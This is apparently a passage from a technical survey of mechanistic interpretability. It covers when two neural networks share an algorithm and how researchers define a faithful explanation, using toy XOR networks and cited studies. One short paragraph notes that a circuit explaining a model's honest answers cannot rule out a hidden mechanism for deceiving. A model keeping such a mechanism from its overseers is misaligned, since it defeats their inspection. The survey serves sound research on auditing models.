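The scores match the earlier circuit findings, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their representations differ even if their algorithms were the same. A better test would compare models that share an architecture and training data but use different algorithms.

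The high scores within families are also surprising, because models of different sizes share no weights, unlike a model's variants, which share all of them. The scores may be high because the linear maps were too flexible. GPT-2 small's hidden vectors have 768 entries, so an unrestricted linear map could usually fit 200 sentences perfectly, whatever the other model represents. The result therefore depends on how the maps are restricted or whether they are tested on new sentences.

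Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 names parts of speech, given examples such as "tree:noun", with how it does ordinary next-word prediction on 100 sentences from the web. Congruity was 0.48 over all predicted tokens, and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets or quotation marks and for punctuation that ends a sentence. They had expected this because predicting these tokens seems to depend mostly on grammar. But they chose the groups of tokens by intuition, and a higher score doesn't show which computation the tasks share.

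### What the proofs guarantee

To define equivalence exactly, Sun and Toneva start with a distance, d, between two implementations on the same architecture. It measures how much their internal values differ over the task's inputs, counting only the values an experimenter can observe. They then define two quantities:

- The distance between two algorithms, d_interp, is the Hausdorff distance between their implementation sets. For every implementation in either set, we find the nearest one in the other set, and then take the largest of these distances. The algorithms are ε-approximately equivalent if it is less than ε.
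- The interpretive compression of an algorithm, κ, is the diameter of its implementation set, meaning the largest distance between any two of its implementations.

For example, suppose one algorithm's implementations are at 0 and 1 on a line, and another's are at 0 and 5. The implementation at 5 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour in the other set. This is the largest such distance, so d_interp is 4. The algorithms' compressions are 1 and 5, respectively.

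More general descriptions have higher compression. A description that specifies every internal value has one implementation and zero compression, while "compute the answer" is implemented by every network that solves the task. Allowing unrestricted alignment maps has a similar effect, since Sutter and colleagues proved that almost every network that solves the task then implements every algorithm for it.

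Sun and Toneva's sufficient condition for equivalence is

d_interp ≤ κ1 + κ2 + d_repr + 2ω + δ1 + δ2 + Δ.

Here d_repr is the distance between the two networks' representations, restricted to linear maps that don't stretch any vector. Δ bounds how much the networks' outputs differ, and ω bounds how much of the observable computation is missing from the representations. δ1 and δ2 measure how far each network's hidden layers are from being linear transformations of its output, and vice versa. If the right-hand side is small, the algorithms are nearly equivalent. The proof also assumes that the second algorithm has some implementation on the first network's architecture with equally good representations.

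The sum includes the compressions, so this condition is useful only for algorithms whose implementations are all very similar. For example, if two algorithms have the same implementation set and each has a compression of 5, the distance between them is zero, but the formula guarantees only that the distance is at most 10 plus the other terms.

The necessary condition is meant to show that equivalent algorithms have similar representations. If the algorithms are ε-approximately equivalent, then

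ε ≥ (d_repr − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (Lip + 1),

where Lip limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the representations. But a lemma in the same paper proves that d_repr is never more than δ1 + δ2 + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and the condition rules nothing out.

The lemma holds because we can predict one network's hidden layers from the other's by way of their outputs. If δ1, δ2 and Δ were all close to zero, any two networks would have nearly the same representations, whatever algorithms they ran. Representations can therefore distinguish algorithms only when the hidden layers contain more than a linear copy of the output. In that case, the slack terms in both conditions are large.

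A third result links these quantities to Congruity. It gives a lower bound on p, the probability that a network's own variants are closer:

p ≥ 1 − P(own distance > κ1 + ε) − P(other distance < d_interp − ε),

where we can choose whichever positive ε gives the best bound. As written, this can't be correct. If ε is very large, both probabilities are zero and p has to be 1, even when the two implementation sets are identical and p should be about a half. The derivation works if κ1 + ε is at most d_interp − ε, which requires the two sets to be further apart than the first set is wide. Even with this correction, the proofs provide little support for using Congruity in practice, so the case for it rests mostly on the experiments.

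### Why the level of detail has to be fixed

One might prefer a definition of equivalence that doesn't depend on how much detail we include. Sun and Toneva prove that such a definition fails, because any two networks with the same function would count as equivalent. They give three reasons:

- We can describe both networks as a single step that turns inputs into answers. At this level, their algorithms are identical.
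- We can build a third network that runs both of the originals side by side and averages their answers, like the four-unit XOR network at s = 0.5. Each original is then a valid description of part of the third network.
- If each network has a component that doesn't affect its answer, we can translate all the values in one network into values of the other's unused component. This works because the points of a space with any number of dimensions can be matched one to one with the points of a line.

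A useful definition therefore has to fix the algorithm's variables and restrict the alignment maps. In Congruity, the experimenter does this implicitly by deciding which alterations leave the algorithm unchanged. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of comparison depends entirely on this decision. The Clock and the Pizza would probably count as different algorithms if we made variants only by altering inactive components, but they would be equivalent by definition if we accepted any network that fits the remainder template. Because the result depends on which variants we allow, we can't use Congruity to determine how many algorithms there are.

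The method also depends on circuit discovery to choose the variants. Sun and Toneva point out that it doesn't need a minimal circuit, only a list of components that don't matter, which is much easier to find. But GPT-2 has many circuits for one task, so a component outside one circuit may belong to another. Different circuits could then give different variants and scores.

Altering a trained network also misses most implementations of its algorithm. For example, changing a few attention heads in GPT-2 will never produce a network that learned the same algorithm from a different starting point. Sun and Toneva calculate how many variants a reliable estimate of compression needs. If 1,000 small balls cover an implementation set, and a random variant has a 0.1% chance of landing in each ball, about 9,900 variants are enough for 95% confidence. They used ten for each language model. No number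 of variants is enough if the alterations can't reach some part of the set.

### Straight paths between networks

Another approach compares the parameter settings themselves. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The barrier at a point on this line is

L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − λL(θ₁) − (1 − λ)L(θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two settings and λ is between 0 and 1. Since symmetries can put equivalent networks far apart, researchers usually try to remove them first, for instance by reordering one network's units to match the other's.

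Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, investigated whether a barrier reveals a difference in mechanism. They trained some image classifiers on photographs with a small box whose position indicated the correct label, and others on the same photographs without boxes. The first group relied on the box and the second on the picture. After reordering, a barrier remained on the straight line between the two kinds of network, but a curved path with low loss was easy to find. They conjectured that if no straight path with low loss connects two networks, after allowing for symmetries, their mechanisms must differ. They proved this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer.

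They also used barriers to change what a network relies on. They took a network trained with boxes in 60% of its images and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning with a moderate learning rate barely reduced its reliance on the box. Their method adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the old and new settings, and the other makes the network respond similarly to images with and without boxes.

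| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but a different picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The barrier term alone had a similar effect here, with 68.8% accuracy when the box was in a random position. On another dataset, it produced networks that did much worse with the misleading cue than without it. A barrier can therefore push a network towards a different mechanism, which may not be a better one.

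However, Lubana and colleagues define a network's mechanism by the input changes it ignores, not by its internal steps. On binary inputs, the XOR networks A and B respond identically to every change, so they have the same mechanism in this sense. Yet no reordering or rescaling of their hidden units makes the straight path between them error-free. The outgoing weight of A's second hidden unit is negative, while both outgoing weights in B are positive, so this weight must pass through zero somewhere along the path. At that point only one hidden unit affects the output, and one unit can't compute XOR. A and B are hand-built, and the conjecture is mainly about trained networks, but the example shows that a barrier can exist between networks that respond to the same changes.

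The absence of a barrier doesn't show that two networks share an algorithm either. The four-unit XOR network moves from A's algorithm to B's along a straight line without errors, because it has enough units for both. Lubana and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with different mechanisms can be linearly connected.

Extra width may have a similar effect in trained networks. According to *BUMP* (2026), a reordering method called Git Re-Basin connected independently trained networks only if they used a particular kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes two small networks that classify the same data perfectly but have a barrier between them under every ordering of their units. Later researchers extended the Git Re-Basin method to other kinds of network.

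Barriers can also remain because researchers haven't removed all the relevant symmetries. Lubana and colleagues considered only reorderings, and thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter for trained networks. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that reordering alone often left barriers between transformers. When they also rotated the vectors that pass between layers and matched attention heads by their combined weight matrices, they found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. A barrier that remains after reordering is therefore weak evidence that two transformers use different mechanisms.

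Some barriers accompany differences in behaviour. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites work in which language models with a barrier on the straight line between them generalised differently. But *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that linear connectivity holds to different degrees in two families of large models, Pythia and OLMo. It suggests that training data, starting parameters and the course of optimisation all affect connectivity, so the cause of any particular barrier may be hard to identify.

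### Similar representations, different computations

Measuring the similarity of two networks' representations is much easier than finding a path between the networks, and it works for networks of different sizes. Researchers have proposed more than thirty ways to measure it. The main difficulty is that a representation contains information the network may not use.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. They prove that two such networks can have the same representation but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. For example, suppose a network's hidden units are x and 100y, with outgoing weights of 1 and 0. Its output is x, but its representation mostly reflects y. Changing the outgoing weights to 0 and 0.01 makes the output y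 without changing the representation. Removing the second unit from the original network changes the representation but not the output.

Braun and colleagues find that this freedom shrinks if a network has to tolerate noise in its parameters. In the example, changing the unused unit's outgoing weight from 0 to 0.01 would add y to the output, so a network that tolerates such noise can't have large unused activations. Noise in the inputs doesn't impose the same restriction. Similar representations may therefore be better evidence of similar computations in networks trained to tolerate parameter noise.

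*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But it defines functional similarity by the information that could be extracted from a representation, while Braun and colleagues consider what the network outputs. If two networks have the same hidden layer, the same information can be extracted from both, even if their outputs depend on different parts of it.

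Conversely, networks can use similar algorithms even when their representations have different shapes. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) cites recurrent networks for which this was true. One alternative is to compare how hidden states change over time. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) reports that a measure of this kind captured differences in computation, but it used the gap in the networks' accuracy to measure those differences. The accuracy gap is reasonable for a task with only one workable strategy, but it would be zero for modular addition, where very different-looking networks all reach 100%.

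Congruity partly addresses this problem by using a network's own variants to estimate how much its representations can change while the algorithm stays the same. In the linear example, the variants would show that most of the representation is irrelevant to the output, but only if they changed the idle unit enough. If the variants leave most of the unused information intact, Congruity can still count a difference in what two networks store as a difference in what they compute.

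## What should "faithful" mean when an algorithm has many implementations?

An explanation of a network is faithful if it describes the network's internal computation. Researchers measure this in at least four ways, which can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

The XOR networks are a simple test for a definition of "faithful". A good definition should reject B's algorithm, "x and not y, or y and not x", as an explanation of A, which runs "OR and not AND". It should also accept "OR and not AND" as an explanation of the tripled A, which differs from A only by rescaling.

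### The same outputs

Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same output for every, or nearly every, input in a stated set. "OR and not AND" passes as an explanation of both A and the tripled A, but so does B's algorithm. This definition ignores every difference between parameter settings in the same functional equivalence class, so it can't rule out any algorithm that gives the right answers.

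Circuits have to meet a slightly stronger requirement, because they consist of the network's own parts. Researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result can depend heavily on the kind of ablation, as it did when we removed h2 from network A. If we propose that h1 alone is A's circuit for XOR, its score ranges from 25% to 75%:

| Value given to h2 | Share of correct answers |
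|---|---|
| Zero | 75% |
| Its average, 0.25 | 25% |
| Its value on a randomly chosen input | 69% on average |

The second result is fragile, but the circuit is the same in all three rows, so each score depends on more than the circuit.

Another common score measures how much of a behaviour the circuit can restore. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the circuit's activations from a clean prompt and calculates

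recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Asiaee calculated this for several indirect object identification circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit of 13 attention heads had a recovery of 0.972, and one with only three heads had 0.964. Those three heads copy the name to the output. Their clean activations already contain the result of the earlier steps, so a high recovery doesn't show that the circuit includes the heads that work out which name to copy.

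### The same intermediate steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. They describe the target as the network's "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and argue that this account is unique.

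The definition doesn't specify how to compare a logical value with an activation. If we write true as 1 and false as 0 and compare the numbers directly, the total squared errors over the four bit pairs are:

| Explanation | Error for A | Error for the tripled A |
|---|---|---|
| "OR and not AND" | 1 | 33 |
| B's algorithm | 7 | 51 |

The correct explanation of the tripled A has a much larger error than the wrong explanation of A. A direct comparison also favours more detailed descriptions. The algorithm that counts the ones in the input matches A's hidden units with zero error, although "OR and not AND" also describes A correctly.

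It is more reasonable to translate the activations first, for instance by treating any value above zero as true. "OR and not AND" then fits both A and the tripled A perfectly. B's algorithm fits neither under any translation, because each network produces the same hidden values for (1, 0) as for (0, 1).

But if we can choose any translation, we may accept wrong explanations of other networks. In the variant of A with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y), h1 is 1 only for the input (1, 0) and 2 only for (0, 1). We can therefore read both of B's variables from h1, even though exchanging the values of h1 and h2 shows that the network runs "OR and not AND".

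Idle units cause the same problem without any translation. In the four-unit XOR network at s = 0, two units calculate B's variables exactly but have no effect on the output. If an explanation only has to match some of the units, B's algorithm counts as faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic explanations should be causal, which would exclude idle units, but their definition of explanatory faithfulness compares only activations.

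### Right values from the wrong mechanism

A network can even match another network's values at every layer but compute them differently. Olah (2025) demonstrates this with transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A transcoder replaces one layer of a network. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input using only a few features at a time, which makes it easier to interpret than the original. Olah, who works at Anthropic, calls the results preliminary and asks readers to treat them with low confidence.

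The original layer in his experiment takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each entry:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

Each entry in the training inputs is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data learned the original units almost exactly. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). The transcoder now learned a feature that responds to p and outputs p, and its features for the first three entries no longer responded to p. The transcoder had memorised p, although nothing in the original layer recognises it.

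For example, a transcoder might contain the feature ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and write its value to the first three outputs. On p, the feature is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. If we lower the first entry to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the memorising feature returns 0.9 for all three, assuming no other feature responds.

The transcoder memorises p because training penalises it for using many features, and one feature for p incurs a smaller penalty than three. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

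This is a problem for any definition that compares only the values at each layer. Olah points out that replacing a network one layer at a time limits how far the mechanisms can diverge. Two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But the replacement for a single layer could still use a different mechanism.

To fix this, he proposes comparing the two layers' Jacobians, which list how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Each of the first three outputs depends only on its own entry at p in the original layer, but equally on all three entries in the example above. Adding a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly mixed.

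Olah doesn't claim this is the ideal solution. A transcoder could reduce the penalty by using features that have large gradients but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable, because when features share neurons, some of the Jacobian reflects interference between them.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to memorised examples. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose features can affect several later layers. In a small logical task with a known solution, these transcoders replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, and common penalties for using many features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder can imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in a language model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable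 yet unfaithful* raises a similar concern about models trained to have few nonzero weights, whose circuits researchers extract by pruning.

Another way to detect such differences is to test more inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove that a replacement stays close to the original throughout a continuous region around a prompt. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ for which they can verify that

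‖MLP(H) − TC(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for every hidden state H in the region,

where MLP is the original layer, TC is the transcoder and the left-hand side is the largest difference in any output entry. They use a similar condition for sparse autoencoders. Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with this goal reduced the verified bound by about 90%.

But they could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of its 20 most active features. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of prompts when they replaced one word with a synonym. An explanation that changes with the wording may therefore still be faithful, because the model's behavior can change too.

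A small δ in a region around p would rule out Olah's memorising feature, but it constrains only outputs. The two ramp networks discussed earlier give the same output for every real input, yet their hidden units are active on opposite sides of their thresholds.

### Matching interventions

A definition based on interventions also tests what happens when we change the network's internal values. Asiaee expresses it as an average:

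fidelity = 1 − average of d(network's output, algorithm's output),

where d is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the two outputs differ after matching interventions. If d is 0 for the same answer and 1 for a different one, and the interventions are exchanges between inputs, this is interchange-intervention accuracy.

With one hidden unit for each variable, this definition gives both right verdicts, as the earlier tests on A and the tripled A showed. It ignores rescaling, reordering and any other difference that the alignment map can compensate for. With unrestricted maps, the definition is too permissive, because B's algorithm then passes on the variant with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y). Even with linear maps, it can accept parasite features and variables that work only through dormant pathways.

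The exchange probability, which Asiaee wants researchers to report, greatly affects the average. He tested simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and each intervention exchanged each remaining unit with a fixed probability.

| Units kept | Fidelity with exchange probability 0.1 | Fidelity with exchange probability 0.5 |
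|---|---|---|
| Those with the most variable activations | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| A random half | 95.4% | 52.1% |

At the lower probability, even a random half of the units seems to be an excellent explanation, probably because such small changes rarely alter the predicted digit. Fidelity also depends on the choice of d. In one test with a probability of 0.5, it was 67.4% when Asiaee compared only the predicted digits and 57.8% when he compared the predicted probabilities.

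### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide a network's parameters, θ, into components P1, P2 and so on. Each component is a complete list of parameter values, many of which may be zero. They call a decomposition faithful if the components add up to the original:

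θ = P1 + P2 + ... + PC.

In practice, they train the components to minimise the mean squared difference between the two sides. They point out that this is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. They also want each component to be simple and each input to need as few components as possible. For instance, a model's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in many layers but still form a single component, which we could remove without affecting unrelated answers.

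We can split network A into an OR component, containing all the weights and biases of h1, and an AND component, containing those of h2. They add up to A exactly. The two units of network B add up to B, which differs from A by a total squared error of 18, so B's algorithm fails as a description of A. But the sum of A's components also differs from the tripled A, by 8.4, so "OR and not AND" fails as a description of the tripled A unless we rescale the OR component too.

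The requirement also has a loophole that would let B's algorithm count as a faithful explanation of A. We can take B's two units as components and add a third, the remainder A − B. The three add up to A exactly, and removing the remainder doesn't change any answer on bits, since that leaves network B.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, close this loophole by distinguishing two requirements. A decomposition is parameter-faithful if the components add up to the weights. It is mechanistically faithful if, for every input, we can remove the components that the input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. If we remove half of the remainder in the XOR example, the network becomes

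output = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(y − 0.5),

which is wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 1). The false explanation therefore fails. So do A's original components as an explanation of the tripled A, because removing half of that remainder makes the output for (1, 1) about 0.67. The rescaled components leave no remainder and pass.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For each training input, we could invent a component that makes the network give the right output on that input alone. We could then add a remainder to make the total correct. This is a lookup table, and we could build it without examining the network's internals. It reproduces every training output if we use one component at a time, but fails when we leave other components in, because they interfere.

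Testing every combination of removals is impossible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore trains a small function to predict, from 0 to 1, how necessary each component is for each input. It then multiplies each component by a random number between that prediction and 1, and trains the modified model to match the original output. The 2026 method also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging multipliers.

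The 2026 paper applies this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active components, and each token needed an average of 205. Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Removals chosen to do damage had a much larger effect. The divergence from the original model's predictions (zero when they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps. The decomposition is therefore fairly faithful under random removals but not under the worst ones.

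Requiring complete robustness may also be too strict, because a search for the worst combination of removals can add up many tiny effects from parts of the network that hardly matter, and so rule out short descriptions that are accurate in almost every case. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require, but they suggest basing the answer on the removals researchers might realistically perform and the inputs they care about.

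### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps to prove something about the network, in this case that the network's accuracy is at least some number. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a number closer to the true accuracy, or both.

A larger version of network A shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Suppose it has 20 input bits with sum s, hidden units h1 = ReLU(s) and h2 = ReLU(s − 1), and the same output as before, h1 − 2h2. The network now checks whether exactly one bit is 1. Testing every input would take 1,048,576 runs, but the hidden units depend only on the number of ones, so 21 cases are enough. Tripling h1 doesn't make the proof longer. An explanation like B's, which distinguishes inputs by which bit is 1, doesn't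 provide this shortcut.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number they attend to most. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture with the result of that calculation for one network's weights. The calculation assumes the worst possible values for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this approach a pessimal ablation.

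| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Analyse the attention pattern, the copying and the direct path separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without one algebraic trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, networks that fit the explanation more closely tended to have better guarantees. For the type with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation.

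The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the general argument applies to every network with this architecture. A correct explanation can still give a poor guarantee if the proof uses it badly. The last two rows of the table cover the same networks and the same explanation, and differ only in how cleverly the proof combines two quantities, so the score partly measures the skill of whoever wrote the proof.

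Small errors can also make a guarantee useless. This happened when Gross and colleagues approximated three of the weight matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, even though the actual errors mostly did not accumulate. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the accuracy of the guarantee and its simplicity by the length of the proof, and the two usually trade off. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since found useful proofs for networks trained on modular addition and other groups, and more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle for larger models is having to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions* proposes building them from a crosscoder, which finds features shared by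 several layers, but leaves the formal proof to future work.

### Too strict or too loose

The table compares the main definitions on the two XOR tests. A good definition should have "fails" in the first results column and "passes" in the second.

| Definition | B's algorithm for A | "OR and not AND" for the tripled A |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers on bits | passes | passes |
| Same intermediate values, compared directly | fails | fails |
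| Same intermediate values, with above zero as true | fails | passes |
| Matching interventions, one unit per variable | fails | passes |
| A's original components add up to the weights | fails | fails |
| Rescaled components, tolerating partial removal | fails | passes |

These results illustrate a dilemma in defining "faithful". If the definition is strict enough to single out one parameter setting, an explanation of A stops being true after a change that has no effect on the computation, and we can't learn anything from it about a second network trained on the same task. But if the definition is loose enough to cover the whole functional equivalence class, we learn nothing about the inside of the network from a faithful explanation.

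None of the definitions specifies which differences to ignore. The ones that give the right verdicts avoid both extremes because someone has already made that choice. We chose to treat every positive activation as true, assign one unit to each variable, and rescale the components along with the network. Sun and Toneva's interpretive equivalence requires the same kind of choice.

Compact proofs partly avoid the dilemma by separating a general argument, which covers every network with the same architecture, from a calculation that checks whether a particular network fits that argument. However, the proofs establish only how accurate a network is, and an explanation can help prove this without describing every step of the network's computation.

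Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, draw a different distinction, between faithfulness and complexity. They look for the simplest faithful description, and restructure models into simpler parts without changing their function. Simplicity then gives a reason to prefer one faithful explanation to another. But if only the function has to stay the same, restructuring could replace one algorithm with another, so we still have to specify what else it must preserve.

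### Declaring what a claim covers

The most practical remedy is to stop calling explanations faithful without qualification. A researcher should declare the level of detail, including how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, and the inputs and interventions for which the claim holds. For network A, the full claim might be:

*On bits, h1 above zero means OR and h2 above zero means AND. If we exchange the value of either unit between any two inputs, the network gives the answer that "OR and not AND" predicts.*

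This claim is more general than a description of one parameter setting. It is true of A, the tripled A and every network with

h1 = ReLU(x + ty), h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h1 − (1 + t)h2,

where t is any number above 0.5. A has t = 1, and the variant with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y) has t = 2. The claim is also false of B, so it tells us something about the inside of the network.

Changing any part of the declaration gives a different claim. If we require h1 to count the ones in the input, A passes but the network with t = 2 fails. If we allow any real numbers as inputs, the claim makes no sense until we define OR for values such as 0.5. If we allow any reversible translation, B's algorithm also faithfully explains the network with t = 2. This doesn't contradict the original claim, because the two claims use different translations. The new claim is much less informative, because its translation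 contains the answers that the algorithm predicts.

Olah's transcoder shows that the declared range has to include the cases that matter. The claim that the transcoder matches the layer's outputs on its training data is true despite the memorising feature, but it becomes false if extended to small changes to single entries of p. Someone who wants to know how the layer responds to new inputs needs the extended claim to be true.

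Researchers could also choose a range after seeing which one gives the best score. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several kinds of intervention and correcting for the number of explanations tried. He acknowledges that a reliable estimate of a score doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful account of a model used in science doesn't establish that the world works the same way.

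A precise declaration still doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will pass. Méloux and colleagues found two units that could each serve as OR in the same formula. Both explanations passed the same kind of intervention on the same inputs, so declaring the range more carefully wouldn't have settled which unit to choose.

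## Does non-uniqueness defeat the interpretation of networks?

When two explanations of a network pass the same tests, it may not matter which one we choose. It depends on how they differ and what we want to use them for. There are four main possibilities:

- Relabellings differ only by a symmetry, such as the order of the hidden units or the scale of their values.
- Copies are places in one network that carry out the same algorithm or the same step of it, such as the two OR units that Méloux and colleagues found.
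- Levels are more and less detailed descriptions of one computation, such as "count the ones" and "OR and not AND" for XOR network A.
- Rivals are different algorithms that agree on every tested input but not on all others. If we test A only on bits, B's formula is a rival explanation of it, since the two formulas disagree at x = y = 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues treat both copies and rivals as incompatible explanations, so their totals don't show how much harm the multiplicity does.

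### What each kind costs

Suppose first that we want to predict how a network will respond to new inputs. Relabellings and copies do no harm, because they all lead to the same prediction. A less detailed description, such as "OR and not AND", which covers only bits, may not give a prediction at all. Rivals are the main danger, because B's formula gives the wrong answer for A on half of the unit square, and no test on bits would reveal this.

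Copies become a problem when we want to change a behaviour. We can add a second AND unit to A:

h1 = ReLU(x + y), h2 = h3 = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h1 − 2h2 − 2h3.

This network still computes XOR. It has two perfect circuits, one with h1 and h2 and one with h1 and h3, since either pair gets every answer right with the third unit removed. Suppose we have found only the circuit with h1 and h2, and want to turn XOR into OR by removing AND. Setting h2 to zero doesn't change the answers, because h3 still brings the output for (1, 1) down to 0, so we have to remove both h2 and h3.

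We could have caught this with an interchange intervention. If we replace h2's value on (1, 1) with its value on (1, 0), "OR and not AND" predicts an output of 1, but the network still outputs 0. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour on its own without controlling it in the full network.

Researchers have had similar surprises with language models. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study of how a GPT model recalls facts. Finding the layers that carried a fact did not ensure that researchers could edit it there. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misdescribed what these layers do. Another possible reason is that the model stores copies of the fact elsewhere.

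Interpreting a network with a rival algorithm also leads to failed edits. According to B's algorithm, A's h1 detects "x and not y", so A should still output 1 for (0, 1) when h1 is set to zero. But A then outputs 0 for every pair of bits. Even between relabellings, an edit can fail when we copy it from one network to another. Setting h1 to 1 makes A output 1 for (0, 0), but in the tripled A, h1 must be set to 3 to get the same output.

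The hardest thing to show is that a mechanism is absent. We can show that a mechanism exists by finding one working circuit, but to show that there is none, we have to rule out every place it could be and every form it could take. In the network with three hidden units, someone who removed h2 and saw no change might conclude that the network doesn't use AND. Searching individual neurons may also not be enough, because a concept can be missing from each of them and still exist as a direction across many.

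This is a serious limitation for research on deception. He and colleagues ask whether a model represents an intention to deceive in particular parts of the network or throughout it. A circuit that accounts for a model's honest answers wouldn't rule out a mechanism for dishonest ones.

| | Predicting new inputs | Changing a behaviour | Claiming that a mechanism is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabellings | no harm | harm if we copy an edit without translating it | harm if the search depends on labels or scale |
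| Copies | no harm | harm | harm |
| Levels | a coarse description may give no answer | we have to translate the edit into activations | harm if the search covers only one level |
| Rivals | harm | harm | harm |

### One kind of state, many physical forms

Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar possibility, that physically different systems can be in the same psychological state. Such a state is called multiply realisable. In 1967, Hilary Putnam used this idea against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were a particular physical state of the brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different brain could be in that same state. Putnam thought such a match unlikely, and proposed instead that pain is defined by its functional role.

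Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. People can pay with coins, a cheque or strings of shells. These have nothing interesting in common physically, but economists can still find laws about payments. Fodor concluded that a science can have its own laws even if its categories don't match any categories in physics.

This suggests that large implementation sets are a reason to study algorithms. If very different parameter settings all carry out "OR and not AND", a description of the algorithm covers all of them, while a list of weights covers only one.

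Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that a category with very different physical forms may be an unreliable basis for generalisation. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on samples of one may tell us nothing about the other. Networks have this problem for some properties. A and its variant with h1 = ReLU(x + 2y) both run "OR and not AND" on bits, but for x = 0 and y = 0.3, A outputs 0 and the variant outputs 1. The shared algorithm supports conclusions about the inputs and interventions that its definition covers, and we have to test anything else separately.

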